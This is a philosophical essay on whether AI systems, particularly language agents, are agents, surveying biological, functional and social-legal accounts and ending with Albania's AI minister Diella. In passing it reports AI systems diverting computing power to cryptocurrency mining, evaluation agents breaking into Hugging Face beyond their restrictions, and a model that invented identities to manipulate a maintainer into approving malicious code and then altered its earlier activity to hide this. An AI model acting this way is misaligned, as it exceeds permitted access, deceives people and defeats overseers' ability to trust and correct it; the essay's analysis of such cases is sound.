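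The biological view also has trouble with purposes unrelated to survival. A hunger striker acts for an end of her own by refusing what her body needs. Many defenders of the view are enactivists, who hold that minds arise from the way living bodies interact with their surroundings. In *How you think about minds influences how you view the world*, Sheffield interviews one of them, the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger, who holds that a mind is something a body does, not software that could move to another device. Enactivists can say that habits and social life add further norms to the biological ones, and that the hunger striker acts on these. But they need another argument to show that such norms could arise only in something alive.

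### Basic, autonomous and moral agency

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also start from the bacterium, which they call a basic agent, one that responds to its surroundings in pursuit of a goal. They adopt three conditions for basic agency from Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, and consciousness is not one of them. A basic agent interacts with its environment, acts without constant outside direction, and modifies its behaviour through experience.

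An autonomous agent must also be able to set and rank its own goals, have worthwhile options to choose from, and be able to reflect critically on its values. Formosa and colleagues show why the options matter with Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later. He makes a choice, but he is hardly directing his own life. A moral agent is also responsible for what it does, unlike a bear that steals food from campers.

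They conclude that current AI systems are not even basic agents, which ranks ChatGPT below a bacterium in agency. They argue that these systems pursue objectives that designers fixed in advance, do not learn from experience as it happens, and have no body through which to engage with the world. The claim about learning is too strong for language agents. If a website rejects a booking, a language agent can try another approach even though its weights stay the same. Miehling and colleagues count this kind of adjustment to context as a form of adaptation.

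The complaint about fixed objectives could also be made about a bacterium, because no bacterium chose survival as its goal. Formosa and colleagues write that agents pursue "self-defined objectives". For a bacterium, this can only mean that the goal arises from the kind of thing it is. If so, an AI system's goals count against it at the bacterium's level of agency because they come from outside the system, not because it can't choose them.

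Choosing one's goals matters for autonomy. Formosa and colleagues compare current AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values that the systems cannot critically revise. The comparison supports the claim that AI lacks autonomy, but not the claim that it lacks agency, since people with such an upbringing still act. Formosa and colleagues also leave open that future systems could have a limited form of moral agency without being conscious.

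### Borrowed goals and the power to refuse

*Do AI agents have minds?*, a philosopher's 2026 essay in Information Age, argues that the sub-goals a language agent sets itself are meaningless apart from the human aims they serve. Similarly, a footballer's aim of running past a defender makes sense only because she is trying to score, and scoring makes sense only as part of playing football. On this view, a program must have goals that don't depend on a human's to count as an agent. The essay also treats perceiving and thinking as tasks we perform to achieve goals, so a system without goals of its own would have no mental states.

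The football example shows that a sub-goal needs a larger goal, but not that both must belong to the same agent. A courier who turns left because a customer wants a parcel delivered still aims to turn left. A defender of the essay could answer that the courier has her own reasons for working, such as her wages. But this adds the premise that a chain of purposes must end in something the agent itself cares about, which is again Taylor's view.

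It is also doubtful that people set all the larger goals. In the Mint opinion piece *Microsoft AI CEO*, the head of Microsoft AI writes that AI agents have no underlying motivations and are designed to pursue goals that humans set. But LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* describes models that act as though they had goals of their own, such as an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency. The example shows that an agent's behaviour can depart from what people asked for, but not that the agent cared about the money.

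A 2026 article in Social Europe defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its proposed test is whether a system can refuse a task on the basis of its own values or interests. The article applies this test to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, during an evaluation in July 2026. It takes the break-in as evidence that they lacked agency, because they escaped their restrictions only to serve the task, whereas real agents would have tried to get free.

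People also carry out absurd and harmful orders, and we still call them agents. The author replies that agency depends on being able to refuse. A person who obeys such an order has to overcome something in herself, perhaps her judgement or only her discomfort, and this is why we hold her responsible. The author thinks that AI systems have nothing to overcome, because they have no ends that an order could conflict with.

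Some of the OpenAI agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical. The Social Europe article attributes this to random variation, since the same models refused in some runs and joined in during others. This inconsistency is some evidence that the models weren't acting on a settled principle, but people also apply their principles inconsistently. Testing whether the refusals depended on what was wrong with the task would be more informative.

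A record of refusals also could not settle whether a system has values of its own. Under this test, a refusal counts only when it comes from the system's own values, so we would need to know whether it has any before we could interpret the refusal. A system that does not seek freedom may still have goals of its own, since those goals might not include freedom. The author's warning about danger does not depend on whether a system has its own values or goals, because an instrument can do great harm in pursuit of a badly specified goal.

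### A newborn, a conscript and a bacterium

The criteria also have consequences for living things, and some of these are uncomfortable. The table gives the most natural reading of each criterion.

| Criterion | Newborn | Conscript | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has original purposes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Has second-order volitions | No | Yes | No |
| Makes strong evaluations | Not yet | Yes | No |
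| Regulates its own survival | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has autonomous agency | No | Partly | No |
| Can refuse a task for its own reasons | Hardly | Yes | No |

A newborn cries because she is hungry, and the hunger is hers although she did not choose it. So originating a goal cannot mean choosing it, or newborns would not be agents. She can turn away from a bottle, but nobody can set her a task, so the refusal test barely applies to her. She has no view about what kind of person to be, but Taylor can still call her a person because he requires only that a person be the kind of being who is "in principle capable" of making choices and adopting life-plans. That phrase might seem to admit a machine that could acquire these capacities through more training. To exclude such a machine, a defender of Taylor would have to say that a child's growth develops capacities that belong to her nature, whereas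 training adds them from outside.

Suppose an army drafts a man and orders him to dig a trench he thinks is pointless. The trench serves the army's purpose, but he digs for purposes of his own, such as avoiding punishment and getting home. He could refuse, even if he never does. If refusal means execution, his options are nearly as poor as those of Raz's man in the pit, which limits his autonomy without making him a tool. Now suppose indoctrination has left him unable to question any order. The refusal test implies that he is no longer an agent, but that is hard to believe of a man who still gets hungry and misses his family, so Taylor's criterion is more plausible in his case.

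A bacterium is an agent on the biological view, though Taylor mentions only animals and human beings as having original purposes. Anyone who counts it as an agent has to accept that a thing can have purposes of its own without thinking or feeling. The objection to machine agency would then be that a machine has no life to maintain, not that it lacks feeling. Having a life to maintain gives the bacterium a stake in what it does, but it is still far from being a social agent, because it cannot make a promise or explain why it broke one. A language agent can produce both the promise and the explanation, though on this view it has nothing at stake in either.

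## The view that working beliefs and goals are enough

A third group of philosophers holds that a system is an agent if it has beliefs and desires and acts on them, whether or not it has a life to maintain or anything at stake. On this view, usually called functionalism, a state counts as a belief if it keeps track of how things are, and as a desire if it steers behaviour towards some outcome.

### Three features and a simple robot

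Christian List and Philip Pettit defended a version of this view in their book *Group Agency* (2011), which is mainly about companies, courts and states. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List applies the same definition of an agent to machines. Under this definition, an intentional agent has representational states, which encode how things are, and motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be. It can also act on both, so when they don't match, it tries to change the world to fit the motivational state. For example, List wants tea, believes there is some in the kitchen, and goes there.

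The book's example is a robot, which Pettit (2023) describes again in *Five elements of group agency*. The robot's only goal is to keep the objects on a surface upright. It has wheels, a mechanism for grasping, levers for lifting, and receptors that scan the glasses, cups and bottles on a table.

Suppose a bottle falls over. The robot's next scan updates its representational state, r, which now registers a bottle on its side in a certain place. Its motivational state, g, specifies that everything should be upright. The robot acts as long as r and g differ. It drives to the bottle, adjusts its grip to the bottle's size and shape, and lifts it. When a later scan registers the bottle as upright, r matches g and the robot stops.

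The robot responds to what it has registered, which may differ from what is on the table. In poor lighting it may register a fallen bottle as upright and leave it there. Pettit calls this an epistemic failure, because the robot has got the facts wrong. It may also register a bottle correctly but knock it off the table while trying to lift it, which is a practical failure. Pettit requires an agent to be reliable in both respects only in normal circumstances.

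Pettit thinks an agent must be able to pursue its goal in significantly different circumstances by changing what it does, which he calls purposive flexibility. The robot, for example, can deal with a tall bottle on the left or a small cup on the right. Pursuing a goal is not enough, because a sunflower reliably turns towards the sun, and he thinks it would be implausible to call it an agent.

Pettit applies the same requirement to groups. Suppose some strangers on a beach form a human chain to rescue a drowning child. They act together, but their organisation doesn't settle what the group would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been stuck on a cliff. A company has procedures for deciding what to do when circumstances change, and these usually settle what it would have done. Pettit therefore counts the company as an agent in its own right and the strangers only as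 individual agents acting together.

### The same features in a language agent

A language agent has a plausible candidate for each feature. When it books a trip to Lisbon, its representational states include the search results and notes in its working text, and the patterns of activity this text produces in the network. Its weights also store relevant information about airlines that the model learned in training.

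The motivational state is best understood as the user's request together with the model's inclination to carry out requests. A model trained only to predict text might treat "book me a flight to Lisbon by Friday" as the opening line of a story. The request steers the system because later training has made the model inclined to do what it is asked. The score that the model received in training is a less likely candidate for the motivational state, since, as Ward (2025) points out in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, a system trained by reinforcement learning may not adopt the reward as its own goal.

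The software tools and the loop give the agent the capacity to act. When the Friday flight sells out, the working text no longer matches the request, so the agent searches for another airline, or for a flight to Porto and a train. It can also fail in both of the ways Pettit describes, by misreading the date of a flight, or by choosing the right flight and misspelling the passenger's name.

Flexibility is harder to establish. Ward observes that language models sometimes change their behaviour for seemingly arbitrary reasons, such as irrelevant features of the prompt. If the agent respects the Friday deadline when the request is polite but ignores it when the request is curt, it is less clear that the deadline is guiding its behaviour. Experiments on the stability of language models' preferences are relevant here, since the functional view only defines what to look for.

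### When prediction is evidence of agency

We usually can't inspect a system's states directly, so we infer them from behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance is the best-known method. He contrasted it with the physical stance, in which we predict what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of nature, and the design stance, in which we assume it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. Neither works very well for someone playing against a chess program, who does better to assume that the program wants to win, work out its best move, and expect that move.

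Dennett counted anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance as an intentional system (quoted by List). Volcanoes and the solar system don't qualify, because physics predicts them better. Dennett thinks that if a chess program qualifies, we don't need to ask further whether it really has beliefs and desires, whereas List treats successful prediction only as evidence that it does.

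These positions give different results when a prediction succeeds for the wrong reason. We can predict that a glove puppet will reach for a biscuit by treating it as wanting the biscuit, but the beliefs and desires behind the movement are the puppeteer's. Language models raise a similar worry because they learned from text that people wrote. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, asks whether we are predicting the model or ourselves. The comparison fails when a language agent deals with a new situation, because no person is choosing its next step. But the worry is a good reason to give little weight to predictions about conversations that resemble the training text.

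List's argument from prediction to real agency also requires attributions of agency to be necessary for explaining behaviour, not just convenient. He developed the argument for groups. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents with goals, and theorists of international relations did the same with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. List argues that if we cannot explain a thing's behaviour without attributing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for believing that it has the property. Physicists believe in electromagnetic fields for the same sort of reason. The justification is provisional because a better theory might do without the property.

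A sailor learns no more from calling the sea angry than from a weather forecast, but some AI behaviour is harder to explain without goals. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) cites an example from a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several identities, and tried to manipulate one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. These steps have little in common except that each would help to get the code approved by someone who did not know what the code did. The model may have been reproducing patterns of deceit from its training text, as a sceptic could say, but that removes the goal from the explanation only if it also explains why the model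 produced these particular patterns in this order.

Some philosophers want evidence from inside the system as well. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea distinguishes approaches that treat representing a goal as just showing a certain pattern of behaviour from approaches that require real internal representations. He argues that approaches of the second kind should require some unity of purpose. An agent would then need goals that cohere, not just a collection of goal-like states that each control some behaviour.

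Ward offers two tests of agency and regards them as essentially equivalent. The first is whether it is useful to describe a system in terms of beliefs and goals. The second is whether the system adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. But the chess program easily passes the first and fails the second, since it can do nothing outside chess. The second test is closer to Pettit's idea of flexibility and is the better guide to whether a system has goals of its own.

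### Agency as a profile

One way to deal with such mixed cases is to profile each system on several dimensions instead of looking for a single test. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung (2025) uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, the ability to affect the surrounding world directly, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. He argues that these profiles are more informative than the alternatives and allow finer comparisons between systems.

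The scores below are rough and purely illustrative, and they are not Dung's. They rest on an everyday reading of his five terms.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | Language agent | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Autonomy | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Direct effect on the world | Low | None | Medium | High |
| Long-term planning | None | Medium | High | Low |
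| Acting for reasons | None | Low | Disputed | Medium |

The chess program looks many moves ahead and everything it does serves one goal, but it plans only within a game and shows its moves on a screen for someone else to make. The thermostat has a more direct effect because it heats a room. The language agent can plan and carry out a long series of steps, including real payments, though it acts through software and usually starts when someone asks it to. The dog often acts without prompting but does little long-term planning. On Davidson's view, it would score zero for acting for reasons because it has no language.

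We cannot always tell from their profiles which of two systems is more of an agent. One is clearly more of an agent if it scores at least as high as the other on all five dimensions and higher on at least one. By this test, the dog is more of an agent than the thermostat. But the dog and the language agent each score higher on some dimension, so we could rank them only by deciding how much planning is worth compared with autonomy, and we would need a separate argument for that weighting.

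How much a system looks like an agent also depends on which dimensions are used. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook uses eight: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity (the ability to reflect on one's goals and reasons), structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence. He applies them to a video recommendation system trained to maximise viewing time. It does very well on goal-directedness and structural coherence but very poorly on reflexivity and embodiment. On Dung's list, lacking a body would count against a system only to the extent that it limited what the system could do. A language agent that can empty a bank account therefore looks more like an agent on Dung's list than on Crook's.

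### Eight kinds of agency

Fourie argues that a profile measures a system's capacities but doesn't show what type of agency it has. His typology, published in August 2026, therefore classifies agency by its nature (moral or legal), mode (individual or collective) and locus (human or non-human), which gives eight types.

| Nature | Mode | Locus | Example | Fourie's classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
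| Moral | Individual | Human | An adult | Conventional |
| Legal | Individual | Human | An adult signing a contract | Conventional |
| Legal | Collective | Non-human | A corporation that sues | Conventional |
| Moral | Collective | Human | A nation blamed for a past wrong | Contested |
| Legal | Collective | Human | A people liable for reparations | Contested |
| Moral | Collective | Non-human | A corporation blamed for a harm | Contested |
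| Legal | Individual | Non-human | An animal, or perhaps an AI system | Controversial |
| Moral | Individual | Non-human | An AI system blamed for a harm | Controversial |

Fourie doubts that any AI technology meets the high standard for moral agency. He separates legal agency from moral agency so that we can ask whether an AI system's acts should have legal consequences without first settling whether anyone could rightly blame the system. The functional view does not answer the legal question, because having working beliefs and goals is not the same as having the power to make a contract.

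The typology is less helpful for groups of AI systems. A swarm of language agents is collective and non-human, so its legal agency would belong in the same row as a corporation's, which Fourie calls conventional. Corporations fit that row because the law has long recognised them, but no legal tradition treats such a swarm as it treats a company. The typology's three dimensions do not capture this difference.

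### Floridi's agency without intelligence

List's and Dung's accounts of agency both include something that functions as a goal. Luciano Floridi goes further, claiming that systems such as ChatGPT can act successfully without any need to understand, reflect or be intelligent. He calls them "intelligence-free agents" (quoted by van Lier).

The claim builds on three criteria for basic agency, none of which mentions beliefs or desires. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed them in 2004, and Formosa and colleagues use them. A system is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other. It is autonomous if its internal state can also change without directly responding to anything outside the system. It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rule by which that state changes.

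An ordinary thermostat is only interactive, because it does nothing until the temperature changes and always follows the same rule. A newer model that lowers the heating at night by its own clock, and learns when the household gets up, meets all three criteria. A language agent adapts if we count the notes it keeps as part of R, but not if R is only the model's weights. Floridi and Sanders accept this, because they hold that whether something is an agent depends on which of its features we are considering.

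Van Lier's first objection is that a language model doesn't produce meaningful text alone. A person has to write a suitable prompt, check the result and ask for corrections. Borrowing an idea from Sven Nyholm, she argues that the model and its user act together as a collaborative agent, to which the user contributes intelligence. She was writing about chatbots in 2023, and the objection is less convincing for a language agent that works through a long task without anyone checking the steps. It also leaves much of Floridi's claim unchallenged, because van Lier accepts that the model itself can generate text without understanding it.

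Van Lier's second objection is that Floridi and Sanders define agents too broadly. They first describe an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they admit that this description does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. She replies that we already have the words "cause" and "force" for such things. In Floridi's usage, she argues, only the adjective in a phrase such as "rational agent" explains anything.

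Van Lier does not discuss the three criteria, which would exclude the earthquake because it does not learn from anything. A river is harder to exclude because it and its banks act on each other, its water keeps moving between storms, and a flood can cut a new channel that changes how the river responds to the next flood. Floridi could reply that the river's real rule is the physics of erosion, which never changes. But by the same reasoning, a neural network's real rule is its learning algorithm, which also stays the same while the network learns. The network seems to differ from the river in that its changes make it better at something. Adding that condition brings goals back into the definition, which is a reason to prefer List's version to Floridi's.

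Van Lier prefers to reserve "agent" for things that have some control over what they do. She suggests that an agent behaves in stable patterns but can always depart from them, an idea she takes from the philosopher Edmund Husserl. For example, a friend who always orders coffee can choose to order tea today. Van Lier admits that one can argue either way about language models, which generate text from learned probabilities with an element of chance. Chance alone does not seem enough to satisfy the condition, since nobody thinks that a loaded die controls how it lands.

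### Does the view make thermostats agents?

The usual objection to the functional view is that it counts too many things as agents. A thermostat's temperature reading, set point and switch seem to supply all three of List's features. If that is enough to make it an agent, the view describes automatic control rather than agency.

Some of its defenders answer that agency comes in degrees. Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that no AI system is an agent under a narrow notion, which requires humanlike mental states, while every AI system is one under a broad notion, so neither can distinguish a robotic vacuum cleaner from a far more capable machine. He proposes a scale with further sets of criteria in between, perhaps based on how young children and apes keep track of what others have seen. The thermostat's tiny score on such a scale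 is not a problem for the view, because having some agency doesn't mean having much.

Even if agency comes in degrees, we sometimes need to know whether something counts as an agent. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), van Lier and Muñoz-Gil argue that having some agent-like qualities is categorically different from being an agent, because we treat agents differently. For example, people whose cat pushes things off tables stop leaving mugs there, because they know what sort of thing to expect even if they can't be sure what the cat will do. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil therefore propose a threshold. An agent's actions must depend on what it has learned and achieved as an individual, on the range of things it can do, and on its surroundings, and those actions must in turn change all three. They concluded that large language models did not yet meet this standard, but that adding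 memory and tools might enable them to. Developers have since added both, so the conclusion about the models does not automatically apply to language agents.

Different treatment also may not require a sharp boundary. The law lets people drive at a fixed age, although the ability to drive safely develops gradually. We could likewise require certain precautions from a chosen level of agency upward, even though nothing special happens at exactly that level.

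The other reply is that we should attribute desires to a system only when doing so helps explain what it does. We can predict everything a thermostat does from one simple rule, so attributing a desire for warmth to it adds nothing. List says that some AI systems with limited capacities might be best viewed as advanced tools, and a thermostat is simpler than any of his examples.

This reply needs care, because what we need to explain behaviour seems to depend on how much we know. A physicist with unlimited knowledge could predict a traveller's movements from her atoms, without mentioning Lisbon. Someone who knew nothing about electricity might find it useful to imagine that the thermostat hates the cold. If agency depended on the observer's knowledge, the traveller would stop being an agent when the physicist observed her.

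A better test is whether an explanation that left out the goal would miss anything. The traveller might book online, telephone the airline or ask her brother to do it. The physicist would explain each case separately in terms of atoms, and would miss that all three are ways of getting to Lisbon by Friday. The thermostat has only one way of heating the room, so the simple rule leaves out nothing comparable. A language agent that turns to another airline, and then to a train, is more like the traveller. Pettit's demand for flexibility and List's appeal to explanation therefore lead to the same answer: a goal helps explain a system's behaviour when the system can reach it by many routes. The test excludes most thermostats but probably includes the table-top robot, although its goal is trivial and it cares about nothing.

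### An agent that nobody can hold to account

Calling the table-top robot an agent settles very little about how to treat it. If it knocks over a vase, blaming it is pointless. List sets more requirements for moral agency than for intentional agency. Van Lier illustrates the difference by noting that we don't hold a cat responsible for scratching the couch, but may hold a twelve-year-old responsible for writing on the wall.

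Political life demands other abilities. Pettit argues that a group agent such as a company or state must be able to make and honour commitments, which it does through a spokesperson or an agreed procedure for speaking on behalf of the whole group. The robot cannot promise anything. A language agent can write "I will confirm your booking by noon", but we cannot tell from its working beliefs and goals whether this commits the agent, the user or the company that runs it.

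A system can also have a large effect on social life without being a social agent. Crook argues that the video recommender lacks most of the features by which people recognise agents, such as a body and movements it starts by itself. It can still pursue watching time even when this conflicts with what its users want from their lives, and he thinks this helps to explain digital addiction. On the functional view, the recommender may well have a goal and may be achieving it against its users' interests. But users do not address it, bargain with it or ask it to explain itself, because most do not realise there is anything there to deal with.

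## The view that social practice and law make agents

On the fourth view of agency, something is an agent if others give it the standing of one, by addressing it, relying on its word, holding it to account or letting it act in law. Companies already have this standing. When a landlord sues a company for unpaid rent, the judge asks whether the company exists in law, who signed the lease and whether that person had the authority to sign, but not whether the company wanted to pay. On this view, we should approach machines in the same way, and looking for desires inside a machine would not tell us whether it is an agent.

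In *The Matrix of AI Agency* (2024), the sociologists Anicker, Flaßhoff and Marcinkowski call agency "a socially granted license to issue actions". An entity acquires this licence in social life, and others monitor how the licence is used. The three sociologists sort agents by the abilities people attribute to them and by their power relative to others in a social network.

### Chatbots in conversation

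Symons and Abumusab (2024), in *Social Agency for Artifacts*, argue that chatbots are already minimal social agents. They reject "threshold" accounts, which deny that anything is an agent unless it meets a standard taken from adult human psychology. They think such accounts make it harder to assign blame when something goes wrong. After a crash involving a Tesla on autopilot, for example, an investigator has to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before she can divide the blame between the driver and the developers, even if the car deserves none.

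They also hold that agency varies with the setting. A self-driving car may do well on a motorway but fail to recognise that pedestrians on a narrow street in Lisbon might expect it to drive partly onto the pavement to let an ambulance past. The car has little social agency. A chatbot can't drive, but it acts in conversation, which is part of how people buy things, make friends and argue about politics.

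Symons and Abumusab argue that this counts as agency because a chatbot in conversation meets the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues set for a minimal agent. They say the chatbot is a distinguishable individual, since a conversation has separate parties. It actively shapes the exchange, as a gliding bird adjusts its flight instead of drifting like a cloud. And it regulates what it does by norms, such as the 23 rules for ethical conversation that DeepMind gave its chatbot Sparrow.

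The third condition is the hardest to apply to machines. Barandiaran and colleagues tied an agent's norms to its own survival, but Sparrow's norms came from DeepMind. Symons and Abumusab read the condition more loosely, so that any rule-guided regulation satisfies it. On that reading, an automated telephone menu also seems to qualify as a social agent, which makes the label much less significant.

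Their stronger point is that chatbots change social life regardless of what goes on inside them. In 2023 about 1,000 customers were paying the influencer Caryn Marjorie a dollar a minute to talk to a "virtual girlfriend" trained on recordings of her. Google was preparing an assistant that could attend a meeting in someone's place and deliver their main points. If everyone sent one, there would no longer be a meeting in the usual sense.

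However, Symons and Abumusab do not think that recognition makes a chatbot an agent. They write that its status cannot depend on how humans perceive it, partly because developers exploit our habit of attributing minds to things too readily. They add that chatbots don't really occupy places in human hierarchies, so a chatbot "assistant" is not a subordinate in the way a human assistant is. The philosopher Strasser (2024) is even more cautious, calling conversations with language models "quasi-social", somewhere between using a tool and dealing with another person.

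### Agency as being answerable

Timaite and Castelle's *Agents without Agency* (2025) objects that even Symons and Abumusab treat agency as something an individual has. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, it argues that agency is a status people ascribe to one another and makes no sense apart from accountability.

They take their account from the anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A waiter has flexibility because he controls his movements, arranges them so that the plates reach the right table, and anticipates how the customers will react. He also has accountability, which requires other people, because customers can praise or blame him, and he has a right to enter the kitchen and a duty to bring what they ordered.

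Timaite and Castelle then check six definitions of "agent" from 1990s AI and robotics research, including Russell and Norvig's and Franklin and Graesser's. All six require control over behaviour and some ability to design it for a purpose. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes any part of accountability, namely obligation, since he expects an agent to return a favour. Timaite and Castelle picked the six as typical examples, which illustrate their complaint but do not measure how common the omission was.

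Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment that Fabian Anicker and Florian Golo Flaßhoff ran with ChatGPT. In a questionnaire afterwards, some participants attributed the qualities of an agent to the chatbot and others did not. Timaite and Castelle compare this to Turing's test for intelligence, in which people can also judge the same machine differently.

People can disagree in this way even when there is a right answer. Witnesses may differ on whether a driver was drunk, and a blood test can still prove some of them wrong. The argument therefore depends on the claim that accountability is part of what agency is. This is plausible for waiters and ministers, but less so for a dog walking to its bowl or a castaway who builds a raft with nobody to praise or blame him. Timaite and Castelle could say that the castaway learned to answer for his actions before the shipwreck, but that reply does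 not cover the dog.

To study whether language models deceive people, some experimenters tell a model what it wants to achieve and then look for deceit. Timaite and Castelle argue that this already treats the model as an agent with duties and entitlements. On their view, models are therefore agents, "but only for these researchers". This is a fair warning about experiments that put the goal in the prompt. It is less helpful to someone whose bank account a language agent has just emptied, because she needs to know what the system will do next, and that does not depend on the duties or entitlements anyone ascribes to it.

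Timaite and Castelle suggest asking users whether they would blame an AI agent for a failure, whether they think it can truly answer for what it did, and whether they would give it a gift and expect one in return. They think these questions sound absurd at present, and other evidence suggests that people grant machines little standing. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 entities and, on average, placed the agency of AI systems between that of inanimate objects and that of ants, according to the abstract on the Sentience Institute's website. But if standing is all there is to agency, a change in how people treat machines could make them agents without any change in the machines themselves.

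Timaite and Castelle accept something close to this view. They predict that talk of AI agency will make sense only once people consistently hold AI systems accountable or the law does. California has already granted and revoked licences for self-driving cars, and they regard these as licences for a limited kind of agency. They also warn of "agency washing", in which companies call a product an agent so that blame falls on it. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, report that putting an AI system in the grammatical role of agent changes how people assign responsibility.

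### Hobbes and the bridge

Thomas Hobbes worked out a legal and political version of this idea in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651). For Hobbes, a person is someone whose words and actions count either as his own or as those of another man or thing. He traces the word to the Latin *persona*, an actor's disguise or mask. Someone who speaks for another is the "actor", and the one who owns the words is the "author". If a merchant authorises his servant to buy wool, the servant's bargain binds the merchant.

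Hobbes then allows actors to speak for things that could never authorise anyone. A rector can represent a church, a master a hospital and an overseer a bridge. The bridge cannot authorise the overseer, so he gets his authority from those who own or govern it. He might hire a mason in the bridge's name and pay him out of the tolls. Hobbes adds that this is possible only under a civil government, because such arrangements need laws to uphold them.

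On Hobbes's account, a thing such as a bridge can be a person in law without wanting anything. But the people around it must still want it to stand, or nobody would appoint an overseer to act for it. New Zealand made a similar arrangement in 2017, when it gave legal personhood to the Whanganui River and provided for two people to speak for it.

An AI system could in principle be either party to this relation. People could speak for it, as the overseer does for the bridge, or it could speak for them, as a language agent does when it books a flight in a traveller's name. The second role is harder to fit into Hobbes's scheme. He held that an actor who pretends to have authority binds only himself. If a language agent falsely claimed a traveller's authority, the airline could hold only the agent to the booking, and the agent has no money and no reputation to lose.

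### How a company decides

Companies and states also act without feeling anything. When a company buys a machine, its directors vote, an officer signs, and the law treats the purchase as the company's own. The company still owes the money after all those directors have left. Hobbes thought a crowd becomes one person only through the unity of whoever represents it. List and Pettit think an organisation can also have a unity of its own, because its procedures can lead it to conclusions that its members do not share.

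Suppose a company's rule is to buy a machine if it is safe, affordable and needed, and its three directors vote on each point separately.

| | Safe? | Affordable? | Needed? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Company | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each point passes by two votes to one, so the company buys the machine, although no director thinks it should. List and Pettit use cases like this to argue that we can't infer a group's attitudes directly from those of its members.

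List extends the comparison to AI in a 2021 paper. Both companies and AI systems are non-human, pursue goals, and affect the social world. He argues that since we already treat companies as agents, being human cannot be a requirement for agency, and that under certain conditions an AI system might also bear responsibility and hold limited rights.

The comparison between a company and a language model fails in one respect, because a company has members who want things. Director A votes no on safety because she is worried about the workers, and if all three directors stopped caring about anything, they would soon stop voting. The parts of a language model are numbers and calculations, which have no desires. Its developers and users do have desires, but they are not its members, because its outputs don't come from a procedure in which each of them has a say. A swarm of language agents does have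 members of a sort, but it is no clearer that they have desires than that the swarm does.

List could reply that his definition of a goal doesn't mention members, and the table shows that a company's goal can differ from what any director wants. That seems right about goals. But a company also relies on its directors to understand complaints and to have reasons to care about them. A machine that needed people to do this for it would be more like Hobbes's bridge than like a company.

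### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started that year as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's online portal, where it helped people obtain official documents. A state agency, the National Agency for Information Society, had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026).

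According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, but the government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, 2025). In an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), he said that technology has no friends, does not accept coffee and is not afraid of reprisals, which matters in what he called a country of cousins. Rama thus treated Diella's lack of desires as a qualification for the job. But the people who choose the system's criteria and maintain its software may still favor their relatives.

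President Bajram Begaj approved a cabinet of 16 members on 15 September, but Diella was not on the list, according to the German broadcaster DW. Article 2 of the decree instead gave Rama "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". Tirana Times places the clause in Article 3 of the decree that made Rama prime minister, while Albanian Times' *President signs decrees for Rama’s new cabinet and virtual minister* describes the decrees as creating a virtual ministry led by Diella. All three reports agree that the responsibility went to Rama.

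Critics disputed the appointment from the start. A commentary published by European Western Balkans (2025) argued that it had no constitutional basis and that there had been no public debate. Arab News' *Experts question Albania’s AI-generated minister* reported that the opposition had appealed to the Constitutional Court over who would answer for Diella's decisions. In the same report, the AI researcher and philosopher Jean-Gabriel Ganascia worried that nobody would be able to challenge the decisions of a machine presented as perfect.

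The next dispute was about Diella's face, which belonged to the actress Anila Bisha. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, she had agreed to its use on e-Albania under a contract that ended on 31 December 2025, but says she never agreed to play a minister. She sued the cabinet, the prime minister, the agency and a private company for €1 million. By March 2026, a Tirana court had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the case proceed, Ta Nea reported. A government spokeswoman called the lawsuit absurd and welcomed the chance to settle the matter in court.

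Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, called Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. By September 2026 the agency that built it was under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The investigation shows why replacing a human minister with an AI would not remove human motives from procurement, but it does not prove the allegations against the agency or show that Diella itself rigged anything.

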